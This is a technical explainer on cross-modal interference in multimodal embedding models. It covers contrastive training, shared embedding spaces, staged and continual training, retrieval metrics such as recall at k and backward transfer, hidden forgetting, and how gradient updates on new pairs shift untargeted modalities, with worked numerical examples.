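# Cross-modal interference: how training a multimodal model on new paired data affects modalities it was not meant to change

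## Encoders, shared embedding spaces and training in stages

A multimodal model is a neural network that handles more than one modality (a kind of input or output, such as text, images, audio or depth maps). Developers often continue training such a model after its release on new pairs of matching items, such as sound clips with written descriptions or medical scans with reports. Cross-modal interference occurs when updating the model worsens something the developers did not intend to change, such as its ability to find photographs from a text query. Whether and how this can happen depends on the training objective and on which weights (the adjustable numbers in the network) the modalities share.

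### Encoders and embeddings

An encoder is a network that turns an input of one modality into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called the input's embedding. Most systems rescale the embedding to length 1, so the dot product of two embeddings equals the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1.

In a shared embedding space, matching inputs from different modalities lie close together. For example, a photograph of a barking dog is more similar to the sentence "a dog barks" than to a sentence about bicycles. A program can therefore search images by embedding the query, computing its similarity to every stored image embedding and returning the most similar images.

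Only the similarities between embeddings are meaningful. Applying the same rotation to every embedding in the space could change every number in each vector while leaving every similarity the same. Two equally good models can therefore give the same photograph embeddings that point in quite different directions, so embeddings stored from one model may not be comparable with new ones from the other.

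### How a batch of pairs trains two encoders

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) set the pattern for later models. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each followed by a learned matrix that maps the encoder's output to a common number of dimensions.

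For each training batch of $N$ images and their $N$ captions, the encoders produce image embeddings $u_1, \dots, u_N$ and text embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_N$. The dot products $S_{ij} = u_i^\top v_j$ form an $N \times N$ similarity matrix. Row $i$ contains the similarities between image $i$ and every caption in the batch, and column $j$ contains those between caption $j$ and every image. The diagonal entries correspond to matching pairs, and the other $N^2 - N$ entries correspond to mismatched pairs. CLIP's batch size of 32,768 gives more than a billion mismatched pairs per batch.

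The contrastive loss raises the diagonal relative to the rest. In the direction from images to text it is

$$L_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(S_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(S_{ij}/\tau)}.$$

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption out of all $N$. The loss in the other direction uses the columns instead of the rows, and CLIP averages the two losses. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) gave this kind of loss its usual name, InfoNCE, and described it as the cross-entropy of identifying the one positive sample among the negatives.

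The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly a difference in similarity counts. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 to two others. With $\tau = 1$, the right caption gets a probability of 0.37, hardly better than a guess among three, and the loss for the image is 1.00. With $\tau = 0.07$, CLIP's initial value, the probability is 0.77 and the loss is 0.26. A low temperature also concentrates the loss on the closest wrong captions. At 0.07, the caption with similarity 0.2 gets four times the probability of the one with 0.1, while at 1 their probabilities are almost the same. CLIP learns its temperature along with the weights, but Radford and colleagues capped the scaling factor $1/\tau$ at 100 to keep training stable.

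This loss depends on relative similarities, so it can fall because matching pairs move closer together or because mismatched pairs move apart. It also contains no term for inputs outside the batch. If a batch contains only sound clips and their descriptions, a change in how well photographs match their captions does not affect the loss for that batch.

### Three designs

CLIP has the simplest design, with two encoders that share no weights. They interact only through the similarity matrix, which makes each encoder's loss depend on the other's output.

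A second design aligns several encoders with one anchor modality. Almost no datasets combine text, sound, depth and motion readings of the same scene, but many pair one of these with images. *ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) therefore aligns text, audio, depth, thermal images and motion-sensor readings with images alone. Each modality has its own encoder, except that video uses the image encoder, and the loss is InfoNCE in both directions. Audio and text become aligned with each other because both are aligned with images, even though the model never trains on audio-text pairs. ImageBind classified clips of 50 kinds of environmental sound with 66.9% accuracy by comparing them with the written class names, while random guessing would score under 3%.

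Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *LanguageBind*, used text as the anchor instead and matched video, infrared, depth and audio to it directly, because they judged that most uses require matching with language. Kurpath, Kaithakkodan and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Embed-Mini*, also anchor on text, but they pass the output of their image and sound encoders through the text model, so their system belongs with the single-transformer models described below. ImageBind and LanguageBind keep their encoders separate, as CLIP does, but the anchor's encoder takes part in every kind of pair. ImageBind freezes its image and text encoders, and LanguageBind freezes its text encoder, so training does not change those encoders' weights.

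For the encoders that do change, LanguageBind uses LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, a method that recurs throughout work on updating models. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave a layer's original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and train an addition to it, so that an input $x$ yields

$$h = W_0 x + BAx.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than either $d$ or $k$. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together have 16,384 entries, about 1.6% of the roughly one million in $W_0$. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so at first the layer behaves exactly as before. After training, a developer can merge $BA$ into $W_0$, so that the layer takes no longer to run than the original, or keep it separate and remove it at will. Although the original weights stay fixed, the layer's behaviour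 can change even for kinds of input absent from the new training data, because every input to the layer is processed by $W_0 + BA$ while the addition is in place.

The third design sends all modalities through one transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens (word pieces, image patches, slices of sound) and lets each token draw on the others. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that embeds text, images, audio and video this way. The model averages the transformer's output vectors and projects the average to 3,072 dimensions. The advantage of this design is that a photograph and a question about it can enter as one sequence, whereas CLIP-style encoders process them separately.

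Such models differ in how much they share across modalities. EmbeddingGemma 2, a smaller open model from Google, processes every modality with a 271-million-parameter transformer, but images and sound first pass through separate encoders with 167 million and 305 million parameters respectively (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026, *EmbeddingGemma 2*). *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) shares more of the model, running images, video and audio through a single vision transformer and using separate components only to split the raw input into tokens. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) converts images and audio into discrete tokens before training begins. These tokens share one vocabulary with text, and no vision or audio encoder runs inside the language model.

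Apertus 1.5 trains by predicting the next token rather than by contrastive learning. The same objective is common in unified multimodal models, which both understand and generate images. *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) orders four of these models by how tightly they couple their modalities. Chameleon shares everything across modalities. OmniDiffusion has an equally shared transformer but generates images by filling in masked tokens. DeepSeek's Janus-Pro uses a visual encoder for understanding and a separate image tokenizer for generation, both feeding a shared transformer. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Janus-Pro*, separated the encoder and tokenizer because the two tasks need different representations. BAGEL divides the transformer itself. All tokens share the attention step, where they exchange information, but understanding and generation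 use different feed-forward layers.

| Design | Weights that all modalities use | Weights that belong to one modality |
|---|---|---|
| Two encoders (CLIP) | None | Each encoder and its projection |
| Several encoders and an anchor (ImageBind, LanguageBind) | None, though the anchor's encoder takes part in every pair | Each encoder and its projection |
| One transformer (Gemini Embedding 2, EmbeddingGemma 2, Chameleon) | The transformer, or most of it | Any separate encoders or tokenizers in front of it |

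### Why training comes in stages

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, give two reasons for training on a sequence of datasets, each with its own pair of modalities: multimodal data seldom arrive all at once, and training from scratch on the enlarged collection is expensive. Their formulation assumes separate encoders, and an encoder's weights don't change during any step whose data lack its modality. Wang and colleagues give a third reason, that a deployed model has to learn new concepts and skills while keeping the old ones.

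A model's initial training is also normally divided into stages. Gemini Embedding 2 starts with image, text and code tasks and adds audio and video in the second stage. EmbeddingGemma 2 trains on about 300 billion tokens of text, then some 2 trillion tokens of multimodal data, and finally 600 billion tokens of more selective material. Janus-Pro changes which weights are trained at each stage. The first stage trains the small adaptors between the visual components and the language model, plus the part that predicts image tokens. The second trains everything except the understanding encoder and the image tokenizer, and the third trains the understanding encoder as well.

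A developer who still has the earlier data can keep mixing it into later training. EmbeddingGemma 2 includes text tasks in all three training stages, and a tenth of Janus-Pro's final mixture is plain text. The harder case is continual learning, in which a model trains on a sequence of datasets without full access to the earlier ones. A licence may have expired, or the team may never have had the data. For example, anyone can download CLIP's weights, but not the 400 million image-text pairs it was trained on.

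Forgetting is a loss of performance on earlier data after training on later data. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) use the older term "catastrophic forgetting" for large losses of this kind and provide a standard way to measure forgetting.

### Recall at k and backward transfer

Most studies of shared embedding spaces score retrieval by recall at k, or R@k, the share of queries whose correct match is among the top k results. Suppose five text queries have one correct image each, and the model ranks those images 1st, 3rd, 1st, 8th and 2nd. Two rank first, so R@1 is 40%. Four are in the top five, so R@5 is 80%. All five are in the top ten, so R@10 is 100%.

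The score depends on the size of the collection, since a random ranking of $M$ items puts the correct item in the top $k$ with probability $k/M$. It also depends on the direction of the search. On MSCOCO, a set of captioned photographs, Gemini Embedding 2 has an R@1 of 62.9% from text to image and 78.8% from image to text.

Backward transfer, or BWT, compares such scores over time. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test the model on every task after each training step and enter the results in a matrix $R$, where $R_{i,j}$ is the score on task $j$ after training on task $i$. With $T$ tasks,

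$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right).$$

Each term is the final score on a task minus the score right after the model learned it. Negative values mean forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used classification accuracy for the entries, but any score will do; Liu and colleagues use R@10 for their retrieval tasks. An invented example with three tasks, scored by R@10 in per cent:

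| | Image search | Audio search | Depth search |
|---|---|---|---|
| After image training | 60 | | |
| After audio training | 55 | 40 | |
| After depth training | 50 | 42 | 70 |

Image search ends 10 points below its first score and audio search 2 points above, so BWT is (−10 + 2)/2 = −4 points. The average understates the drop in image search by more than half. BWT also leaves out the last task, so a model that stopped learning after the first step would score zero, which indicates no forgetting.

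### An image search that gains sound

A team might run a photo search on a CLIP-style model. It embeds its photographs once and stores the vectors. When a customer types a query, the system embeds only the query and compares it with the stored vectors. To let customers search for sound recordings too, the team adds an audio encoder and trains the model on pairs of recordings and descriptions. The new data contains no photographs, and the team does not intend to change the photo search.

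Training the audio encoder to match text also changes the text encoder, unless the team freezes it. The same query then produces a different vector, which the system compares with photograph vectors from before the update. If the team had built its search on one shared transformer, the update could change the photograph embeddings too, and the stored vectors would no longer match those the current model produces.

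The second situation also arises when search engineers upgrade a model. *Prototype Perturbation for Relaxing Alignment Constraints in Backward-Compatible Learning* (2025) describes the usual remedy, "backfilling", in which the new model embeds the entire collection again, which takes a lot of time and computation. This is necessary because the embeddings of an old model and an independently trained new one are not inherently compatible, as *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) notes. The team's updated model is a milder case, since it starts from the old weights and may stay close to them. The team has to test it on photographs to find out how close it has stayed, because a test on held-out recordings and descriptions can show excellent audio search even when photo search has become worse.

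## What counts as cross-modal interference, and how to measure it

Teaching the photo search to handle sound could affect photographs in three ways. It could change their embeddings, so that the same photograph gets a different vector. It could change their alignment, meaning the similarities between photograph and text embeddings that the search depends on. It could also change how well the model performs tasks with photographs, such as naming the objects in them. Photographs are an untargeted modality, which is a modality, or an ability in it, that the developers do not mean the new data to change. Cross-modal interference is a harmful change in an untargeted modality's embeddings, alignment or performance that results from training on other pairs.

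These three do not always change together. If two encoders share no weights and an update trains only one of them, the other's embeddings cannot change, but its alignment with the trained encoder can, because similarity depends on both encoders' embeddings. Performance can change even when every embedding stays the same, if the update alters a classifier that takes the embeddings as input.

Whether a change is harmful depends on how people use the model. A new vector for an old photograph does damage if the old vector is still in an index or if another team has trained a classifier on the old embeddings, but the change is not harmful in itself.

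### A rotation in two dimensions

This example uses two dimensions, though real embeddings have hundreds. Suppose image A lies at 0° on a circle and its caption at 10°, while image B lies at 40° and its caption at 50°. Caption A is 10° from image A and 30° from image B. Caption B is 10° from image B and 50° from image A. Each caption is closest to its own image, so text-to-image retrieval is correct for both captions.

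Now suppose that training on sound recordings and descriptions rotates all text embeddings by 25° and leaves the image encoder unchanged. The captions move to 35° and 75°. Caption A is now 35° from its own image but only 5° from image B, so a search with caption A returns image B. Caption B still finds the right image. Correct retrievals have fallen from two of two to one of two, although neither image has moved and the captions are still 40° apart. A search with image B also fails, because the closest caption is now caption A.

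Whether retrieval fails depends on the direction of the rotation as well as its size. In the direction above, retrieval fails once the rotation exceeds 10°, because caption A is then past the midpoint between the images. A rotation of 20° the other way puts the captions at −10° and 30°, and retrieval still works for both.

If both encoders rotate together by 25°, all similarities stay the same, so searches within the model return the same results. Ni, Wei and colleagues (2023) use this fact in *Continual Vision-Language Representation Learning with Off-Diagonal Information* to diagnose a CLIP model that they trained in stages. The model's retrieval got worse, so the two encoders could not simply have rotated together, and measurements confirmed that they had rotated by different amounts.

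A common rotation does break an index of old embeddings. The stored images are still at 0° and 40°, but the new embedding of caption A is at 35°, so the search returns image B, as it did when only the text encoder rotated. *VIBRA* (Yang, Liu and Zhao, 2026) points out that backfilling cannot repair the index once the original images are gone.

### The stability condition

Liu and colleagues state formally what it means to preserve alignment. Let the columns of $U_{\text{old}}$ and $V_{\text{old}}$ be the image and text embeddings of the old pairs before an update, and let $U_{\text{new}}$ and $V_{\text{new}}$ be the embeddings of the same pairs afterwards. The model is stable if

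$$U_{\text{new}}^\top V_{\text{new}} = U_{\text{old}}^\top V_{\text{old}}.$$

Both sides of the condition are similarity matrices, so every old pair, matching or mismatched, must keep its old score. Over a longer sequence of updates, the condition applies to every earlier dataset, and the reference scores for each are those from right after the model trained on it.

In the example, with images as rows and captions as columns, rotating the text encoder by 25° changes the matrix as follows:

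$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.98 & 0.64 \\ 0.87 & 0.98 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.82 & 0.26 \\ 1.00 & 0.82 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A text query returns the image with the largest entry in the query's column. In the first column, the largest entry has moved from image A to image B.

The condition constrains similarities but not embeddings, so training can rotate the image and text embeddings together, satisfy the condition perfectly, and still make an index of stored embeddings incompatible with the new model. The condition allows few other changes to the embeddings. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) proves that if two contrastive models have the same cross-modal similarities on a small set of anchor pairs, the same orthogonal map (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) relates both their image embeddings and their text embeddings.

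This condition is stricter than retrieval requires. As Ni and colleagues note, a change in the matrix causes an error only when a mismatched pair comes to score higher than the matching one. The harmless 20° rotation also violates the condition. The condition rules out improvement on the old pairs as well, because a caption that used to retrieve the wrong image must keep retrieving it.

### Four related effects

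Forgetting can occur within one modality, as when an image classifier that learns to recognise birds gets worse at recognising cars. Testing an encoder by itself helps distinguish this from a loss of alignment. Ni and colleagues trained a CLIP model on MSCOCO and then on five successive parts of Flickr30K, another set of captioned photographs. At each stage they kept the image encoder fixed and trained a single linear layer on top of it to classify ImageNet photographs, a test known as a linear probe. The probe's accuracy fell only from 30.1% to 28.1%, while image-to-text R@1 on MSCOCO fell by more than half. The image encoder had lost little of its ability to distinguish images, but its embeddings matched the text encoder's much less well. The drop in retrieval counts as both forgetting and cross-modal interference, whereas a broken index can be interference without any forgetting inside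 the model.

The modality gap is the separation between the regions that two modalities occupy in a shared embedding space, and it can exist before any update. In the example, the images are centred on 20° and the captions on 30°, so the gap is 10°, and retrieval is perfect. An update that swapped the two captions, moving A to 50° and B to 10°, would leave the gap at 10° but make both retrievals wrong.

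Modalities can also compete when a model learns them at the same time. A model trained on images and sound together may handle images worse than one trained on images alone, because both modalities use the same weights. The right comparison is with the images-only model, since the jointly trained model had no earlier ability to lose. Competition and the loss of earlier abilities can occur together when developers include old data in a later training stage. A control run that continues on the old data alone can help to separate them.

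Some updates improve an untargeted modality. The usual sign of this beneficial transfer is positive BWT, but it can be weak evidence. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, a method for limiting forgetting gave a classification BWT of +0.31 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.46 across ten runs. An average gain can also include losses. In *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations*, Ricci, Biondi and Pernici (2026) count positive flips (queries that fail before an upgrade and succeed afterwards) and negative flips (the reverse). The change in R@k is the share of positive flips minus the share of negative flips, so R@k stays the same if 8 of 100 queries start to succeed and 8 others start to fail.

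### What the measures detect

The table shows the main measures for the two-dimensional example. The last column shows the result of using new caption embeddings to search the image vectors stored before the update.

| Update | Rotation of images / captions | Angles within each modality | Similarity matrix | Correct, new images | Correct, stored images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions rotate 25° | 0° / 25° | Unchanged | Changed | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
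| Captions rotate 20° the other way | 0° / 20° | Unchanged | Changed | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Both rotate 25° | 25° / 25° | Unchanged | Unchanged | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Captions swap places | 0° / 40° | Unchanged | Changed | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The rotation of an individual embedding is the angle between an input's old and new vectors. This measure is the closest to the problem of a stored index. Ni and colleagues found angles above 30° for almost every test image by the end of their staged training. Rotation does not measure whether the other modality moved in the same way, and zero rotation for images does not guarantee good image search, as the first row shows.

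Angles within a modality show whether its internal geometry has changed. Ni and colleagues compute how much the angle between each pair of image embeddings changes after an update. A large change could affect image-to-image search or a classifier trained on the embeddings. But this measure cannot detect one modality rotating relative to another, and it is zero in all four rows of the table.

Measuring changes in the cross-modal similarity matrix comes closest to checking what the stability condition requires. Checking only the matching pairs is not enough, because after the 20° rotation each caption is still 10° from its image, but on the other side, so the diagonal is unchanged while the other entries have changed. Even the full matrix does not detect a rotation shared by both modalities, and the average size of the changes does not show whether any ranking has changed.

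Recall at k does capture changes in ranking, and backward transfer summarises them over a sequence of tasks. However, gains on one task can cancel losses on another. Average forgetting avoids this by subtracting each task's final score from its best score at any stage since the model learned it. In the earlier three-task example, backward transfer was −4 points, but average forgetting is 5 points because the gain in audio search counts as zero. Neither backward transfer nor average forgetting shows flips within a task.

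Both are also usually measured with new queries and newly computed embeddings, so they don't measure retrieval from an old index. Ricci and colleagues therefore compare new-to-old retrieval, which uses the updated model's queries on the old index, with old-to-old retrieval, which uses the old model for both. They call an upgrade backward-compatible only if new-to-old retrieval scores strictly higher. A lower score is a warning sign of interference. In one test, they replaced SigLIP1, a CLIP-style model, with its successor SigLIP2. Image-to-text R@1 on MSCOCO was 47.0% with the old model and 51.1% with the new one after recomputing all embeddings. With new queries and the old index, it was only 36.3% to 41.0%, even after applying the best-fitting rotation. The score varied with the data used to fit the rotation. The two models were trained independently, so this is a harsher case than an update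 to a single model.

The strictest test is exact equality, which requires the same input to give identical numbers before and after an update. Researchers use it mainly to verify that frozen parts of a model have not changed. It rules out improvements as well as damage. Yang and colleagues observe that a new query encoder that perfectly imitates the old one also reproduces its ranking errors. Passing the test shows only that the compared outputs are unchanged. In the first row of the table, the image embeddings pass, but image search is still worse. A model can also fail because of rounding differences too small to affect any result.

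### When correct answers rest on different evidence

These measures might not show that a model has stopped using its images. Suppose a model reads the colour of a banana from a photograph. After training on other tasks, it might answer "yellow" because most bananas are yellow. Its accuracy on photographs of yellow bananas would stay the same, but the model would get a green one wrong.

Chen, Xiao and Tang (2026), in *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning*, look for such changes in language models that answer questions about images. They suppress one source of evidence at a time, for example by masking parts of the image or deleting the text recognised in it, and record how much the model's output changes. They convert these effects into shares that sum to 1, then use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, to compare the shares before and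 after later training. They define hidden forgetting as a drop in accuracy on an old task of at most two percentage points with an average divergence of at least 0.20. That is a large shift, since going from 80% reliance on the image and 20% on the question to the reverse gives a divergence of 0.19 with natural logarithms.

Chen and colleagues trained the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B on eight question-answering datasets in sequence. One version of the training used distillation, which trains the updated model to reproduce the previous model's outputs while it learns the new task. Distillation cut the average loss of accuracy from 3.4 to 1.8 points. But 64.7% of the test subsets that kept their accuracy showed hidden forgetting, and the main source of evidence had changed for 35.9% of the answers that stayed correct.

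These figures need some caution because subsets with a large loss of accuracy cannot count as hidden forgetting, so a method whose forgetting shows up as lost accuracy can get a low rate. In a pilot study, plain sequential training had a rate of 14.4%, against 66.3% with distillation. The pilot also used a much looser measure of drift, which reaches 0.20 when a tenth of the model's reliance moves from one source to another. The paper's appendix also contains protocols for an unrelated method, FedSO, which casts some doubt on its other details.

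Modality contribution drift is a related change in how much each modality supports a prediction. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Modality Contribution Drift in Multimodal Continual Learning*, run a classifier with every subset of its modalities and record its margin $B$, the score of the correct class relative to its competitors. For sound and video, the contributions are

$$\begin{aligned} C_{\text{sound}} &= B_{\text{sound}} - B_{\text{none}}, \\ C_{\text{video}} &= B_{\text{video}} - B_{\text{none}}, \\ C_{\text{both}} &= B_{\text{sound+video}} - B_{\text{sound}} - B_{\text{video}} + B_{\text{none}}. \end{aligned}$$

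The third term is what the modalities add in combination, beyond their separate contributions. Suppose the margin is 0 with no input, 2 with sound, 1 with video and 4 with both. The contributions are 2 from sound, 1 from video and 1 from the combination. If an update changes the margin to 1 with sound and 3 with video but leaves the other two margins unchanged, the contributions become 1, 3 and 0. With both inputs, the classifier is as confident as before but now relies mostly on video. The drift score combines the change in the total size of the contributions with the change in their proportions.

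Protecting accuracy did little to prevent this drift. On AVE, a dataset of audio-visual events, storing old examples for reuse and distilling from the previous model improved accuracy in later stages, but the average drift score was 0.779, compared with 0.813 for ordinary fine-tuning. Two methods for preserving the relations between modalities reduced the change in internal representations by 59% to 70%, but lowered drift scores by only 20% and 10%. Zhang and colleagues prove that contributions can change even when the representations of every subset of modalities stay fixed, because the classifier's decision rule can change.

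Under the definition above, both kinds of drift count as interference when they make the model worse at using an untargeted modality, even if the old test score stays the same. A change in the evidence the model relies on is not enough to show this, because the earlier model may have relied on a shortcut, and a shift from the image to equally reliable text may do no harm. Zhang and colleagues did find that old classes with more drift tended to lose more accuracy. But in 3 of 42 comparisons of individual classes, their method for reducing drift lowered the drift score and increased forgetting. They suggest, but have not tested, that some drift may help when old and new tasks use the modalities in similar ways. A more direct test for harm is to compare the model's accuracy before and after the update on examples in which the usual answer is wrong, such as the green banana.

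## How an update on new pairs reaches another modality

Training on sound recordings and their descriptions can disturb photo search by moving the text embeddings or, in a shared transformer, the photo embeddings. Training on new image-text pairs can also do damage if it moves the two encoders by different amounts.

### The gradient on one embedding

Gradient descent computes how fast the loss rises with each weight, then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. In a contrastive model, this calculation passes through the embeddings. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that the model assigns to caption $j$ for image $i$. The gradient of that image's loss with respect to its embedding is

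$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial u_i} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\sum_{j} P_{ij}\,v_j - v_i\Big),$$

as Yang, An and colleagues (2023), in *CLIP-KD*, derive. The bracket is the probability-weighted mean of the caption embeddings minus the embedding of the right caption. A descent step goes the opposite way, so it pulls the image towards its own caption and pushes it away from captions that the model confuses with it.

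The earlier image has similarities of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 to two others. At a temperature of 0.07, these give probabilities of 0.77, 0.18 and 0.04. The step pulls the image towards its own caption with a weight of 3.3 and pushes it away from the others with weights of 2.6 and 0.6.

The captions receive gradients from the same loss. Let $Q_{ij}$ be the probability that the model assigns to image $i$ for caption $j$, and let $E_{ij} = P_{ij} + Q_{ij}$, minus 2 if $i = j$. For CLIP's full loss over a batch of $N$ pairs,

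$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = \frac{1}{2N\tau}\sum_{j} E_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \frac{1}{2N\tau}\sum_{i} E_{ij}\,u_i.$$

The gradient on an image embedding is a weighted sum of caption embeddings, and vice versa. Each encoder's update therefore depends on where the other encoder currently places its inputs. If the batch pairs captions with recordings instead, the gradients on the caption embeddings are weighted sums of recording embeddings, and image embeddings are not used to compute them.

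The factor $1/\tau$ can make these gradients large. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that CLIP's temperature is 0.01 at the end of pre-training, so continuing training from there multiplies every error by 100. For the image above, the right caption now has a probability of 0.99995, and the pull towards it has a weight of only 0.005. But if the closest wrong caption scored 0.29 instead of 0.2, the probability would be 0.73 and the weight would be 27, whereas the same scores at a temperature of 0.07 would give a weight of 7. Continued training therefore produces small gradients for pairs the model already separates well and large ones for pairs it confuses, which are likely to be common in an unfamiliar kind of data.

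*Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) derives the result of such training when one side stays fixed. For a simplified, linear contrastive loss with a penalty on large embeddings, the best embeddings on the trainable side are weighted combinations of the fixed ones. Caption embeddings trained to this optimum against fixed recordings would therefore lie entirely within the span of the recording embeddings, which would limit how well they could match photographs. The linear loss is only a rough guide to CLIP, however. *CovMatch* (2025) derives it as an approximation of InfoNCE at high temperature, and CLIP's temperature of 0.01 is very low.

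### A moved partner

Liu and colleagues show how an update changes old similarities in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Fixed encoders turn the old images and captions into feature vectors, which form the columns of $X_I$ and $X_T$. Trainable matrices $W_I$ and $W_T$ then turn the features into embeddings. The old similarity matrix is a product of the two linear maps, applied to the features on either side:

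$$S_{\text{old}} = (W_I X_I)^\top (W_T X_T) = X_I^\top W_I^\top W_T X_T.$$

A gradient step of size $\eta$ on new data replaces $W_I$ with $W_I - \eta G_I$ and $W_T$ with $W_T - \eta G_T$, where $G_I$ and $G_T$ are the gradients of the new loss. Multiplying out gives

$$S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}} = -\eta\, X_I^\top W_I^\top G_T X_T \;-\; \eta\, X_I^\top G_I^\top W_T X_T \;+\; \eta^2 X_I^\top G_I^\top G_T X_T.$$

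The first term comes from the captions moving relative to the old image embeddings, and the second from the images moving relative to the old caption embeddings. Both are first-order, so halving the step size halves them. The last term multiplies the two movements, so it is second-order, and halving the step size divides it by four.

If the new data contain only recordings and descriptions, the loss does not depend on $W_I$, so $G_I = 0$ and two of the three terms vanish. With $U_{\text{old}} = W_I X_I$ for the old image embeddings, what remains is

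$$S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}} = -\eta\, U_{\text{old}}^\top G_T X_T.$$

In this linear model, the result is exact for a step of any size. The old similarities all stay the same only if each old caption either doesn't move or moves perpendicular to every old image.

To see what controls the size of the change, suppose the batch has one new caption with features $x_{\text{new}}$, and let $g$ be the gradient on its embedding. Then $G_T = g\,x_{\text{new}}^\top$, and the similarity between an old caption with features $x_{\text{old}}$ and an image with embedding $u$ changes by

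$$-\eta\,(x_{\text{new}}^\top x_{\text{old}})\,(g^\top u).$$

The first product measures how much the old caption's features overlap with the new one's. The second measures how much the gradient, a weighted sum of recording embeddings, overlaps with the image's embedding. A shared embedding space makes the second kind of overlap likely, since the embeddings of a bark recording and a dog photograph should point in similar directions. For a batch of captions, the changes add together, and some may cancel.

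If an old caption shares no features with the new pairs, training on them does not change its embedding. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) states this condition for any linear layer: the output for an old input stays the same if the weight change multiplied by that input is zero. Gradient-projection methods aim to enforce this condition.

### A worked update

Suppose $W_I$ and $W_T$ both start as the identity matrix, which leaves features unchanged. An old caption has features $(1, 0)$, its own image has the embedding $(1, 0)$, and an unrelated image has the embedding $(0, 1)$. The old caption therefore scores 1 with its own image and 0 with the unrelated one.

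The team now trains on a new caption with features $(0.6, 0.8)$, whose recording has the embedding $(0, 1)$. Keep only the part of the loss that pulls a matching pair together, and leave out the temperature. The loss is then minus the dot product of the new caption's embedding and the recording's. With a step size of 0.5, far larger than a real one so that the effect is visible, the text map becomes

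$$W_T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new caption moves to $(0.6, 1.3)$, and its score with the recording rises from 0.8 to 1.3, as the team wanted. The old caption moves to $(1, 0.3)$. Its score with its own image stays at 1, but its score with the unrelated image rises from 0 to 0.3. The formula above also gives 0.3, since the step size is 0.5, the dot product of the captions' features is 0.6, and the recording's vector points in the same direction as the unrelated image's.

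A search with the old caption still returns the right image. But in this simplified loss the pull never weakens, so each step adds another 0.3 to the unrelated image's score. After four steps that image scores 1.2 and the search returns it instead, although neither image's embedding has changed.

The part of the loss that pushes mismatched pairs apart can directly reduce an old caption's score with its own image. Suppose the batch also contains a recording at $(1, 0)$, and consider only the loss for picking the new caption's recording, at a temperature of 0.07. The model gives the wrong recording a probability of 0.054. Starting again from the identity matrix, one step of the same size moves the old caption to $(0.77, 0.23)$. Its score with its own image falls from 1 to 0.77 because the image happens to lie in the same direction as the wrong recording, and the loss pushes the new caption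 away from that recording.

### Shared weights

The old caption moved because it passes through the same matrix as the new one. Photographs and recordings also share weights when they pass through a single transformer.

For a general network $f(x;\theta)$ with weights $\theta$, *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) gives the first-order expansion. A small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights changes the output by $J(x)\,\Delta\theta$, plus an error that grows with the square of the weight change. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is a matrix that records how fast each output number changes with each weight for the input $x$. One step on new data makes $\Delta\theta = -\eta\nabla L_{\text{new}}$, so an old input's output changes by

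$$\Delta f(x_{\text{old}}) \approx -\eta\, J(x_{\text{old}})\, \nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta).$$

If the new loss comes from a single input and has gradient $g$ with respect to the model's output, then $\nabla L_{\text{new}} = J(x_{\text{new}})^\top g$, and the change becomes $-\eta\, J(x_{\text{old}})J(x_{\text{new}})^\top g$. The product of the two Jacobians is the empirical neural tangent kernel. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) interprets it as a measure of similarity between inputs within the model. The larger it is, the more training on one input is likely to affect the prediction for the other. In a linear layer, it reduces to the overlap $x_{\text{new}}^\top x_{\text{old}}$ from the previous example. A recording and a photograph that seem unrelated to a person may still be similar in this sense if they activate the same parts of the network.

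The change in the output is zero if the update touches only weights that the old input does not use, or if the effects of the individual weight changes cancel. Otherwise it may be harmful or helpful. To first order, the loss on old data changes by

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}.$$

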